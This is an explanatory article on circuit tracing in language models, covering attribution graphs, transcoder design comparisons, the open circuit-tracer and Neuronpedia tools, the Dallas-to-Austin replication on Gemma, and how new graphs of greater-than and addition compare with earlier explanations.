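The sum covers the layers from the source's layer up to the one before the target's. The source's activation is aₛ, the direction it writes at layer l is dₛₗ, and the direction the target reads is eₜ. Jₗ describes how the network, with attention and normalisation fixed, carries a signal from where the source writes at layer l to where the target reads.

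In an invented example, the residual stream has two numbers instead of thousands. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 at the word "Dallas". It writes (0.6, 0.2) at one layer and (0.2, 0.6) at the next. A later "say Austin" feature, at the end of the prompt, reads the direction (1, 0.5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.7 for the first layer and 0.5 for the second. If attention carries half of each signal from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, then w = ½ × (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.6, and the edge is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

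A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose "say Austin" also receives 0.9 directly from the token "Dallas" and −0.3 from an error node, for a total of 3.0, and is active above a threshold of 0.5. Setting the Texas feature to zero lowers the total to 0.6, so "say Austin" stays weakly active because of the direct connection. Reversing the Texas feature to −4 lowers the total to −1.8, which switches "say Austin" off.

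An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so influence can't be traced back any further. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to input tokens rather than error nodes. If 30% leads back to error nodes, the score is 0.7. In their joint report of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that error nodes were often so prevalent that they blocked the important paths.

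A short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. Anthropic's usual settings removed about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. That could still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

People therefore sort features into groups, called supernodes, by hand. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. Two people could reasonably draw different diagrams from the same graph.

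In the last step, researchers intervene in the original model. They change the activations in one group, often to the opposite of their normal values, and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. They usually keep the attention patterns fixed here too, so the intervention doesn't test what the graph leaves out about attention.

Anthropic's results mostly agreed with its graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91.

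### How the method left Anthropic

*Circuit Tracing* explained the method mainly on the 18-layer model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper published the same day, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Outsiders could explore the published graphs but could not run the model. Anthropic shared advice on training CLTs, details of the pruning method and the code for its graph viewer, but not the program that computed the graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) noted in *circuit-tracer* that no public version of that program existed when they started work on theirs.

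Anthropic released that work on 29 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the circuit-tracer library in the company's Fellows program, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two lead authors on the original method. Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges led Decode Research's work to connect the library to Neuronpedia, the organisation's website. For the Gemma graphs, the group used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project.

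Each group thus contributed something it already had or knew how to make. Hanna and colleagues concentrated on finding circuits, displaying them and testing them with interventions. They chose not to write another program for training transcoders, because several existed and training was expensive.

On Neuronpedia, a user types a prompt and receives a graph a few seconds later. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*) and more than 7,000 by the time of the August report. At first they could run interventions only through the library, but in August they could also run them on the website.

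A graph's URL records which features the user has selected, how they are grouped and what each group is called. Someone who disagrees with a grouping can change it and send back a new link. This is more precise than describing the disagreement in words, but the tools don't show the two versions side by side.

### Three implementations

EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own programs for computing the graphs:

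| | circuit-tracer | Attribute | Goodfire's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | Two Anthropic Fellows, mentored by two of the method's authors | EleutherAI | Goodfire |
| Available to others | Yes | Yes | No, internal |
| Transcoders | PLTs at first, CLTs added by August | CLTs | CLTs that Goodfire trained itself |
| Early examples | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B | EleutherAI published a graph for a small model, Gelu-4L | GPT-2 small |

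Circuit-tracer is the least independent of the three, because Ameisen and Lindsey helped supervise it and are among its authors. It is more a public implementation of Anthropic's method than an outside check on it.

The August report describes Attribute as an independent release, and Hanna and colleagues call it contemporaneous with their own library. But EleutherAI and Anthropic both contributed to the August report, so its description of Attribute as independent comes from within the collaboration.

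Goodfire gave the fullest account of what it had rebuilt. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, its team reports writing its own code to construct and prune the graphs, which it displayed in Anthropic's viewer. It trained CLTs with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of web text, using a simpler activation function than Anthropic's. Its best CLT, with an average of 79 active features, matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time, which the team considered consistent with Anthropic's results. The team included Liv Gorton, who had earlier found the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1.

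Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations understand the work and implement it properly, according to Lin (2025) in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. He named his own group as one of these organisations but did not list the others. His June post also thanked Gonçalo Paulo and Stepan Shabalin of EleutherAI, Max Loeffler of Goodfire and Anthropic's researchers, so the people working on the different versions were in contact with one another or at least with Neuronpedia.

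This help probably saved weeks of work, and it made mistakes less likely. But it also made the re-implementations less informative, because a team that can ask the authors may never notice a gap in the written description. Since all three programs follow the same steps, they would also share any flaw in the method.

Given the same model, prompt and transcoder, the programs should produce nearly identical edge values, since the calculation involves no human judgement until someone labels and groups the features. The groups' first examples don't test this because they came from different models, and neither Hanna and colleagues nor Goodfire reports a direct comparison. Such a comparison would have needed little computing once both programs could load the same files, and a mismatch would have pointed to a bug or an undocumented choice.

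### What shared files let others skip

Neuronpedia accepted graphs from any program if they followed a common file format. Lin explained that his team had based the format on Anthropic's own data files and added a validator that listed errors and missing fields. Goodfire uploaded a graph for GPT-2 small and EleutherAI uploaded one for Gelu-4L, and neither had to build a website where readers could select nodes, inspect features and save groups. The site also hosted Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so readers could compare them with graphs from public models in the same display.

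The validator checks that a file is complete and correctly formatted, but not that its numbers are right. A graph with every edge miscalculated could still pass.

Shared transcoder weights saved much more effort. According to the August report, saving Llama-1B's activations across all layers for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes of storage, and training the transcoders takes further work. Circuit-tracer users could instead download finished transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and trace a prompt on a free GPU in Google Colab. The library keeps most of the transcoders on disk and loads parts as needed. It also needs only one prompt, while earlier feature-circuit tools required users to assemble a set of examples and choose a measure of the model's performance.

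By the time Hanna and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, they offered transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The PyPI page for a later copy of the library, *circuit-tracer*, also lists gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion. Other tools have built on the library, including the program for training CLTs in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026).

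If the Gemma Scope transcoders split a concept badly or miss it, everyone who uses them will get graphs with the same defect, and agreement between those graphs will be weak evidence that they are correct. Hanna and colleagues designed the library to accept transcoders from other sources, which lets a sceptic trace the same prompt again with different features.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example of the method is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". If a model answers "Austin", researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had only learned that "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together.

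Anthropic found evidence of the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the graph shows the model determining that Dallas is in Texas, then combining Texas with "say a capital" to predict Austin.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B. They traced the prompt, labelled the features by hand and again found a group for Texas. In the graph linked from their paper, this group contains six features in layers 4 to 20, all at the word "Dallas". Other groups stand for "capital", "state" and naming a capital city. When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, they found a group for California in the same way.

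The August report gives a graph for a slightly different sentence, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Here too the Texas features become active before the features for saying "Austin". But the graph also contains shortcuts that run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so Gemma seems to use both the two-step route and a direct association. In the invented example above, the shortcut is the 0.9 that "say Austin" receives from the token "Dallas".

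Researchers then tested the Texas step by changing it:

| Who | Change to Gemma-2-2B | Most likely answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value | Sacramento |
| Lin | Suppressed the Texas group | Albany |
| Lin | Suppressed the "capital" group | Texas |
| Lin | Added a California feature | Sacramento |

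The swap to California is the most persuasive of these tests because the hypothesis predicted a particular answer. If Gemma uses an internal representation of the state to find its capital, changing the represented state should change the answer to that state's capital. In the experiment by Hanna and colleagues, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Few kinds of damage to the model would have made "Sacramento" the top answer, though many could have made "Austin" less likely.

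The hypothesis predicted that Gemma would still name a state capital without the information about Texas, and Albany is the capital of New York. Nothing in the graph predicted that particular city. Suppressing the "capital" group instead removed the request for a capital but kept the information about the state. Lin considered the two results pretty strong evidence for the circuit, though not proof.

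These tests are less informative about the shortcut. The Albany result doesn't show that the shortcut is too weak to produce "Austin" without Texas, because Lin used negative steering, which can push the model away from Texas as well as remove the information. In the invented example, "say Austin" stayed weakly active when the Texas feature was set to zero and switched off only when the feature was reversed. Setting the real Texas features to zero would better test how much the shortcut can do alone. In the California swap, the remaining 9% for "Austin" might come from the shortcut or from Texas features that the researchers missed.

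Multiplying the features by −4 or 10 also puts the network in a state it would rarely, if ever, reach by itself, so the swap shows that these features can control the answer, but not how much they normally contribute. Hanna and colleagues presented the experiment as a case study of what the library can do, and they report no comparison with randomly chosen features changed by the same amount. A fuller test would need that comparison and more U.S. states.

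In a second case study, the researchers gave Gemma an unfinished Spanish sentence about what Michael Jordan plays, which it normally completed with "baloncesto". The graph had separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish, as Anthropic had found in its own models. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value, Gemma continued in English but still wrote about basketball. The case study used Gemma Scope's PLTs, so the agreement with Anthropic's findings didn't depend on CLTs.

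Because the model, transcoders and library are public, readers can re-run the Dallas experiment, but they will find two inconsistencies. The title of the paper's probability chart is the sentence from the August report, while the caption and main text give the original prompt. Hanna and colleagues also say they used a CLT with 2.5 million features, but the graph they link to appears to come from the Gemma Scope PLTs. Every feature number in the graph is below 16,000, whereas a CLT of that size has nearly 100,000 features per layer. Lin's June post had also identified one of the graph's features, number 5943 in layer 21, as part of the Gemma Scope set. Neither inconsistency casts much doubt on the Texas step, but anyone trying to reproduce the 44% and 30% has to find out which prompt and transcoders produced them.

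### What Gemma can tell us about Claude

The Dallas experiment was a replication using new code on a much smaller model from another company. That model appears to take a similar two-step route from Dallas to Austin, which makes the original claim more plausible and shows that the route is not limited to Claude 3.5 Haiku or to Anthropic's internal software.

The Gemma replication cannot confirm that Anthropic described Haiku correctly. Haiku might rely much more on a shortcut than Gemma does, or combine the state and the request for a capital in a different way.

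Some of the agreement could also come from the method. In both experiments, researchers looked for sparse features, fixed the attention patterns and decided themselves which features belonged together. Those working on Gemma already knew they were looking for Texas. The interventions reduce this worry because they change the real model's output, but they do not show what the transcoders missed. Neuronpedia reported that OpenMOSS later produced a version of the Dallas graph that includes attention, but for a third model, Qwen3-1.7B.

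To test the original claim directly, someone would have to trace the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku with new code or a different method. That requires access to the model's internal activations, which Anthropic's release of the tools did not provide.

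## How four teams compared transcoder designs

An attribution graph depends on the transcoders used to build it, and researchers could choose among several designs. Anthropic had compared two of them, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (PLTs and CLTs), on its private 18-layer model. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues extended the comparison to more designs and two public models in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a report on Neuronpedia by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

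### Eighteen authors

The report lists 18 authors, 11 of them as core contributors, but gives no affiliations, so those given here come from other publications. Gorton, Lewis, Loeffler, McGrath, Merullo, Simon and Watts also co-wrote Goodfire's replication of circuit tracing on GPT-2. Lindsey, Ameisen, Batson and Piotrowski were at Anthropic, Hanna at the University of Amsterdam, Lin and Tigges at Decode, Paulo and Shabalin at EleutherAI, and Nanda at Google DeepMind. Callum McDougall had co-written Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, but his affiliation at the time of the report is unclear.

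| Section of the report | Named authors | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of interpretability methods | Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire |
| Findings from attribution graphs | Hanna, Lewis, Ameisen | University of Amsterdam, Goodfire, Anthropic |
| Transcoder designs and training | Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges, Merullo, Paulo | EleutherAI, Anthropic, Decode, Goodfire |
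| Future work | Nanda, Lindsey | Google DeepMind, Anthropic |

The group divided the report by subject, and each section had authors from at least two organisations. Readers can see whom to ask about a section, but not who trained a particular transcoder or ran a particular test. The contribution statements in the Distill articles were more specific. Only two technical appendices carry an organisation's name, one EleutherAI's and the other DeepMind's.

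The transcoder section shows the division of labour most clearly. According to Lin, four teams worked together to develop, train, optimise and benchmark eleven types of transcoder. He did not name the teams, but the section's five authors came from four organisations. The researchers varied the activation function, the connections between layers and the sharing of weights, so the eleven types are presumably combinations of these choices.

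### A common score

The teams needed a measure that meant the same thing for every design, so they compared results using Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score. This score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes.

To calculate it, a program drops the minus signs from the edge values and scales the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix A. A node can also influence the output through other nodes, so the program multiplies the shares along each path and adds up all the paths:

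B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and each successive power of A covers paths one step longer. The replacement score is the input tokens' influence on the output divided by the combined influence of the tokens and the error nodes.

In the invented Dallas example from the previous section, "say Austin" received 2.4 from the Texas feature, 0.9 from the token "Dallas" and −0.3 from an error node. Their absolute values add up to 3.6, so the shares are 2/3, 1/4 and 1/12. Suppose the Texas feature gets three-quarters of its own input from "Dallas" and the rest from another error node, and only "say Austin" affects the output. The token's influence is then 1/4 + (2/3 × 3/4) = 3/4. The error nodes account for the other quarter, so the replacement score is 0.75.

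Deleting features that lower the score cannot raise it, because when the pruning program removes a feature, Lindsey and colleagues add its contribution to the error node for the same layer and token. If the program removed the Texas feature in this example, and the existing −0.3 came from a different layer, the score would drop to 0.25.

The simplest alternative to the replacement score is reconstruction error, the difference between a transcoder's output and the output of the MLP it imitates. It measures accuracy at each layer, while the replacement score measures how much of the whole path a researcher can follow. The two measures usually improved together within one design, but their relationship varied between designs, so a lower reconstruction error did not guarantee a more complete graph.

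A transcoder with more active features can reproduce more of the MLP's output, but the resulting graph is larger and harder to read. The teams therefore compared replacement scores at similar levels of sparsity, measured by L0, the average number of active features per token.

### Matching the designs on GPT-2

The main comparison used GPT-2 small. The researchers trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens and tested it on 260 curated prompts. GPT-2's activations are unusually large at the first token, which could distort the scores, so the researchers put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and left the marker out of the attribution.

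They also kept the number of trained weights roughly equal, because a larger transcoder might perform better just because of its size. Each feature has one encoder (the direction it reads) and a separate decoder (the direction it writes) for each layer it writes to. A PLT feature therefore has one encoder and one decoder, while a CLT feature usually has several decoders.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature has 12 decoders if it is in the first layer and one if it is in the last. *Cross-Layer Coding*, the documentation for a CLT training library by Tigges, gives a total of 78 decoders for the 12 layers, counting each layer's set of features once. That averages 6.5 decoders per feature, or 7.5 weight vectors including the encoder.

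An incremental CLT reduces this number by sharing weights. Each feature has one encoder and one decoder in every layer, and its activity accumulates from layer to layer. The sizes used in the comparison work out as follows:

| Design | Features per layer | Average weight vectors per feature | Weight vectors per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 2¹⁷ = 131,072 | 2 | 262,144 |
| CLT | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 7.5 | 245,760 |
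| Incremental CLT | 3 × 2¹⁵ = 98,304 | 2 | 196,608 |

The CLT had about 6% fewer weight vectors than the PLT and only a quarter as many features, so size could not explain a higher score for the CLT. The incremental CLT had 25% fewer vectors than the PLT, which put it at a slight disadvantage. Each vector for GPT-2 small contains 768 numbers, so the CLT had about 2.3 billion weights, many times more than GPT-2 small itself.

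### What the comparison found

CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs at the sparsity levels the researchers cared about, up to a few hundred active features per token. The best were CLTs with JumpReLU, the activation function Anthropic used. But the researchers did not consider the PLTs dramatically worse, which is reassuring for anyone who had traced a circuit with the Gemma Scope PLTs. The pattern was similar on Llama 3.2 1B, the second model they tested.

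Ameisen and colleagues had also found that CLTs scored higher. For one prompt, their CLT had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for PLTs with the same total number of features. The August comparison replicated the finding on other, public models with a stricter control, roughly matching the number of weights. It was not fully independent, because Anthropic researchers contributed to both studies.

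The size of the gap may also depend on which score is used. Ameisen and colleagues calculated a second score, completeness, which gives partial credit when a graph explains some of an important node's inputs. On the same prompt, the CLT scored 0.80 and the PLTs 0.78. The replacement score penalises long paths, because some influence can be lost to error nodes at each step. If errors supply a fifth of every node's input, 64% of the influence remains traceable after two steps and 41% after four. In a separate example, the average path had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph.

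Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they may leave out steps the model really takes. When Anthropic's 18-layer model completed an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the PLT graph contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that activated one another. The CLT reduced the repeated Copenhagen features to features in the first layer, so its graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that the CLT graph misrepresents the model if the features really do interact this way. A graph with a higher replacement score therefore has fewer unexplained gaps, but it may still describe the wrong mechanism.

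The teams found that the simpler ReLU did nearly as well as JumpReLU, and so did TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations. TopK lets researchers choose the sparsity directly, while the other two need careful tuning. The teams also found it better to train a transcoder with more active features than they wanted in the final graph and prune the rest. They recommended starting with about five to ten times as many, so someone aiming for ten active features per token after pruning would train with 50 to 100.

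### Ideas that did not raise the score

A skip connection adds a linear transformation of the MLP's input to the transcoder's output. It can reproduce any nearly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the rest to the sparse features. It also carries the effects of earlier features forward, so a PLT with skip connections behaves somewhat like a CLT but takes less compute to train. In March, Ameisen and colleagues had speculated that linear transformations shared by all features might provide most of a CLT's benefits.

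On GPT-2, PLTs with skip connections had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally no better and often worse, except when very few features were active. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the skip connections passed on errors from earlier layers. Reproducing those errors would lower the reconstruction error but wouldn't raise the replacement score, which doesn't count what came from error nodes.

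On Llama 3.2 1B, however, skip connections helped overall, though less than a CLT did. They again produced lower replacement scores for a given reconstruction error, but they reduced that error enough to compensate. Without the Llama test, readers might have concluded that skip connections were useless for circuit tracing in general.

The teams also tried fine-tuning a GPT-2 PLT with skip connections. They replaced all the MLPs at once and trained the transcoders both to reproduce each layer's output and to keep the model's predictions close to the original's. They measured the difference in predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

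| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Share of MLP output variance left unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The altered model's predictions became much more like the original's, but the graphs traced slightly less of the influence back to the input, with the score falling by 0.018. The researchers do not report how much the score varies between runs of the same training, so the result is stronger evidence that this version of fine-tuning failed to help than that it did harm. They thought giving more weight to each layer's output might work better, but did not pursue it.

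Incremental CLTs scored about the same as PLTs. With skip connections, they did about as well as full CLTs despite having 20% fewer weight vectors, and the researchers were still investigating why. Another design used the same decoder for a feature at every layer. It needed extra adjustments to work well, and even then it did no better than an incremental CLT.

These results could save other groups considerable time and money. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT on an H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Without these results, a team choosing a design for either model would have to guess or pay for several such runs. It could now give low priority to fine-tuning and to single shared decoders, but it should still test skip connections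 because the results for GPT-2 and Llama differed.

Unsuccessful experiments like these rarely justify their own paper, but they fitted easily into a joint report. They also led Nanda and Lindsey to ask, in the section on future work, why skip connections should fall short if cross-layer connections mainly carry linear effects forward.

### Engineering notes

*Circuit Tracing* had listed two ways of making CLT training cheaper that Anthropic had not implemented. EleutherAI took up both.

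The first was to skip calculations for inactive features. Because few of a CLT's features are active on any token, most of the multiplications in its decoders produce zero. EleutherAI compared five programs that skip them, on about a million tokens, with 524,288 features and 128 active per token. The programs from OpenAI and Meta tied for fastest, taking 0.84 seconds to calculate the outputs, while the slowest took 8.35 seconds. But OpenAI's took twice as long as Meta's to calculate the adjustments to the weights during training. EleutherAI recommended one of PyTorch's built-in options for most users because it was almost as fast as Meta's and more flexible.

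The second was to change how graphics processors share the decoders. If each processor stores the decoders for some of the features, the processors have to add up their partial outputs at every step. EleutherAI's library, clt-training, instead assigns each processor a slice of every output and sends it the short list of active features. In a test on four processors, this method used 47.8% of their theoretical computing capacity, compared with 40% when EleutherAI divided the decoders by feature. EleutherAI said a more efficient approach was possible, but that changing the library to use it would be difficult.

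Google DeepMind wrote its own version for JAX, a software framework that competes with PyTorch. Its researchers divided each layer's features evenly among the processors and had each processor select the same number of active features. This kept communication between processors simple, but features on different processors could no longer compete to be selected, and the team didn't yet know whether this would make its CLTs worse. The team also found an error in the formula behind JAX's approximate TopK function and reported it in an appendix. The error makes the function slightly more accurate than the user requested and slightly slower, and it probably affected few results.

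### A disagreement about shuffling

The August report contradicts *Circuit Tracing* on how much shuffling the training data matters. Researchers normally shuffle the data so that a batch does not consist of neighbouring tokens from a few documents. *Circuit Tracing* reported that training without shuffling led to significantly worse performance. The August report's transcoder section says that leaving out shuffling had minimal impact on the final result, although it made training less stable.

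Both findings could be correct, because the teams trained on different models and the August team thought that large batches might make shuffling less important. But the August team didn't mention the earlier finding or give figures for its own. Ameisen and Lindsey co-wrote both publications, so they could easily have raised the disagreement.

clt-training calculates the model's activations as it needs them, so users don't have to store them, but it can't shuffle the data. If Anthropic's finding about shuffling applies to their model, users will save storage but get a worse transcoder. Tigges's library can train on stored activations and includes a script for shuffling them, so someone could test this by training the same CLT with and without shuffling and comparing the replacement scores.

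### Duplicate work

Lin wrote that the collaboration helped the organisations avoid duplicate efforts, verify and review work efficiently, and cover more designs than one team could in the same time. He was in a good position to know, but he also co-wrote the report and ran the website that published it. He gave no figures for the time saved, and nobody can observe how long a single team would have taken.

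His claim is plausible for the experiments, because once one group had tried fine-tuning or a shared decoder, the others could read the result without repeating the experiment.

Tigges, EleutherAI and DeepMind each developed a program for training CLTs, and all three had to work out how to divide a large CLT among several processors. They duplicated this work partly because their needs differed. DeepMind worked in JAX, and EleutherAI wanted to support people with few graphics processors. Goodfire's own GPT-2 CLTs also overlapped with those in the joint comparison. They were trained on the same number of tokens but had 49,152 features per layer instead of 32,768.

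This duplication could have helped the teams find bugs by comparing results from separate programs. But neither the August report nor Lin's account describes one team re-running another's experiment or training the same transcoder with two programs. Goodfire's published results don't allow this comparison either, because they include the share of next tokens that its CLT matched but not a replacement score. The tests on Llama support several of the GPT-2 findings, but the report doesn't identify who ran either set, so the same team may have run both.

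Lin didn't explain what verification and review involved, and the report contains no reviewers' comments. The main text still contains at least one error, twice referring to "Llama 3.1" when it means the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The CLTs that Lin announced with the report were for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, so an outsider would probably have to retrain the GPT-2 transcoders to check the main comparison.

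## Where the new graphs disagreed with earlier explanations

A high replacement score means a graph leaves little of the model's computation unexplained, but the explanation could still be wrong. One way to check it is to trace a behaviour that other researchers have already explained by a different method. In the August 2025 report, Lindsey and colleagues described two cases in which the graphs differed from earlier explanations, one about comparing numbers and one about adding them. In a third case, about rhyme, they doubted their own graphs.

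### "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17"

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number above 32 is a sensible answer. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of the invalid end years from that of the valid ones. Its average score was 0.817 on a scale from −1 to 1.

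To find the parts responsible, the researchers made a second version of each sentence, with a start year ending in 01. They then replaced what one component sent along one route with what it would have sent for the 01 sentence. If the real start year ends in 32 and the component normally helps the model favour years after 32, it will now favour years after 01, and the score will fall. The resulting circuit contains a few attention heads, which pass on the start year, and the last four of the model's 12 MLPs, which do most of the comparing. When only this circuit received the real sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the score was 0.727, about 89% of the original. When the researchers swapped the two inputs, it fell to −0.366.

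They also looked inside one of the MLPs and found that no single neuron makes the comparison. Each neuron pushes the output years in a fixed pattern that varies only in strength, so one neuron cannot move the cut-off from 11 to 32. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of "greater than".

Goodfire re-analysed the behaviour with the best of the CLTs it had trained on GPT-2. It traced one sentence, with the start year 1711, and picked out the features that most influenced the ten likeliest answers. It then ran about 100 sentences with different start years and measured which end years each feature promoted, as the 2023 study had done for neurons. Some of the features looked odd:

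| Feature | Start years for which it matters | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 425104 | Almost any | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers, which is often wrong |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

Feature 425104 would support 62 as an answer even if the war began in 1790. The most surprising feature was the last in the table, a parity detector. It ranked sixth out of 146 features for the answer 20, although being odd or even doesn't determine whether one number is larger than another. It is also active on "and" in "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggested that it represents opposites in general.

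Goodfire said the neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied in 2023 showed clear greater-than behaviour, and found its own features less tidy. This contrast exaggerates the difference, because Hanna's group had stressed that the neurons do not compute "greater than" individually. In both accounts, the model gets its answer by adding up many imperfect contributions.

CLT features and neurons differ in how specialised their contributions are. A CLT feature, like a neuron, can only push the outputs in a fixed pattern, so the model needs a different mix for each cut-off. With neurons, the model can produce each mix by adjusting many activations slightly. Training penalises a transcoder for every active feature, so it can do better by learning a feature that is active only for start years near 11, and others only for start years near 50. Lindsey and colleagues thought this penalty was the likely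 reason for the features' narrow ranges.

The narrow features could also reflect how GPT-2 itself works. Hanna and colleagues had said that their circuit might work as a lookup table, in which the MLPs have memorised which years come after each start year. They found that the model's internal representations of years were in order, but removing the dimensions that held this order made little difference to the score. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 used the same components and again favoured later years, even though the war must have started before it ended. Goodfire's features fit the lookup-table explanation, but they would look much the same if the transcoder had split up a more general mechanism.

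Goodfire suggested selecting features by their influence over many prompts, which might remove some distractions. That would not explain the narrow ranges, because Goodfire had already tested each feature on about 100 start years. A better test would be to train transcoders of several sizes and sparsity levels on the same model. If the ranges become narrower as the transcoder grows, they are at least partly a product of the transcoder. Researchers could then suppress feature 461858 in GPT-2 itself and check whether the model's answers get worse for start years from 06 to 14 but not for 50.

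Testing the parity detector is even simpler and doesn't require a transcoder. Someone could compare the probability GPT-2 gives to even end years when the start year is odd and when it is even. If the probabilities are the same, the detector has little effect on the answer, perhaps because other features cancel it out.

Neither Goodfire's article nor the August report's account of this case reports any experiments that changed a feature, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such experiments since. Goodfire's analysis could be compared with *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which had already applied transcoders to the greater-than circuit and reported new insights about it. Goodfire doesn't cite that paper. Matching Goodfire's features directly to the 2023 neurons would also be useful, since the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified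 MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

### Adding 57 and 39 on a set of dials

The disagreement about addition is harder to explain by a choice of units, because one account describes a general procedure and the other describes a collection of special cases.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its size along a straight line and its position on several circles, which together form a helix. A circle with period T completes one turn every T numbers. They approximated the activation for a number a as C·B(a), where C is a matrix fitted to the model and B(a) lists nine values: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

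To add two numbers this way, the model adds their angles on each circle. For 57 + 39, the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 57 | Angle for 39 | Sum of angles, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 72° | It leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 324° | 216° | It ends in 6 |
| 100 | 205.2° | 140.4° | 345.6° | Its last two digits are 96 |

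The straight line distinguishes 96 from 196. In principle the line and the largest circle would be enough, but their values are noisy, and the smaller circles make it easier to tell 96 from 95 or 97.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation for its first number with the helix version of the first number from another sum, and measured how much the score of the other sum's answer rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activation, and 6.13 with a standard statistical summary that, like the helix, used nine values. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations damaged the model's addition about as much as removing the activations entirely.

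Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that in GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. MLPs 14 to 18 then build the helix for the answer, and later MLPs turn it into an output. The researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, but they suspected that the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. They also thought that this might be only one of several methods a model uses, since the helix mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

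### The same sum as a lookup table

The graphs contain something closer to the addition tables that children learn. When Ameisen and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a feature that is active when adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimated the rough size of the answer. For 57 + 39, the same scheme would use a feature for "ends in 7 plus ends in 9" to produce a final 6, and features for numbers near 57 and 39 to place the answer in the nineties, which together give 96.

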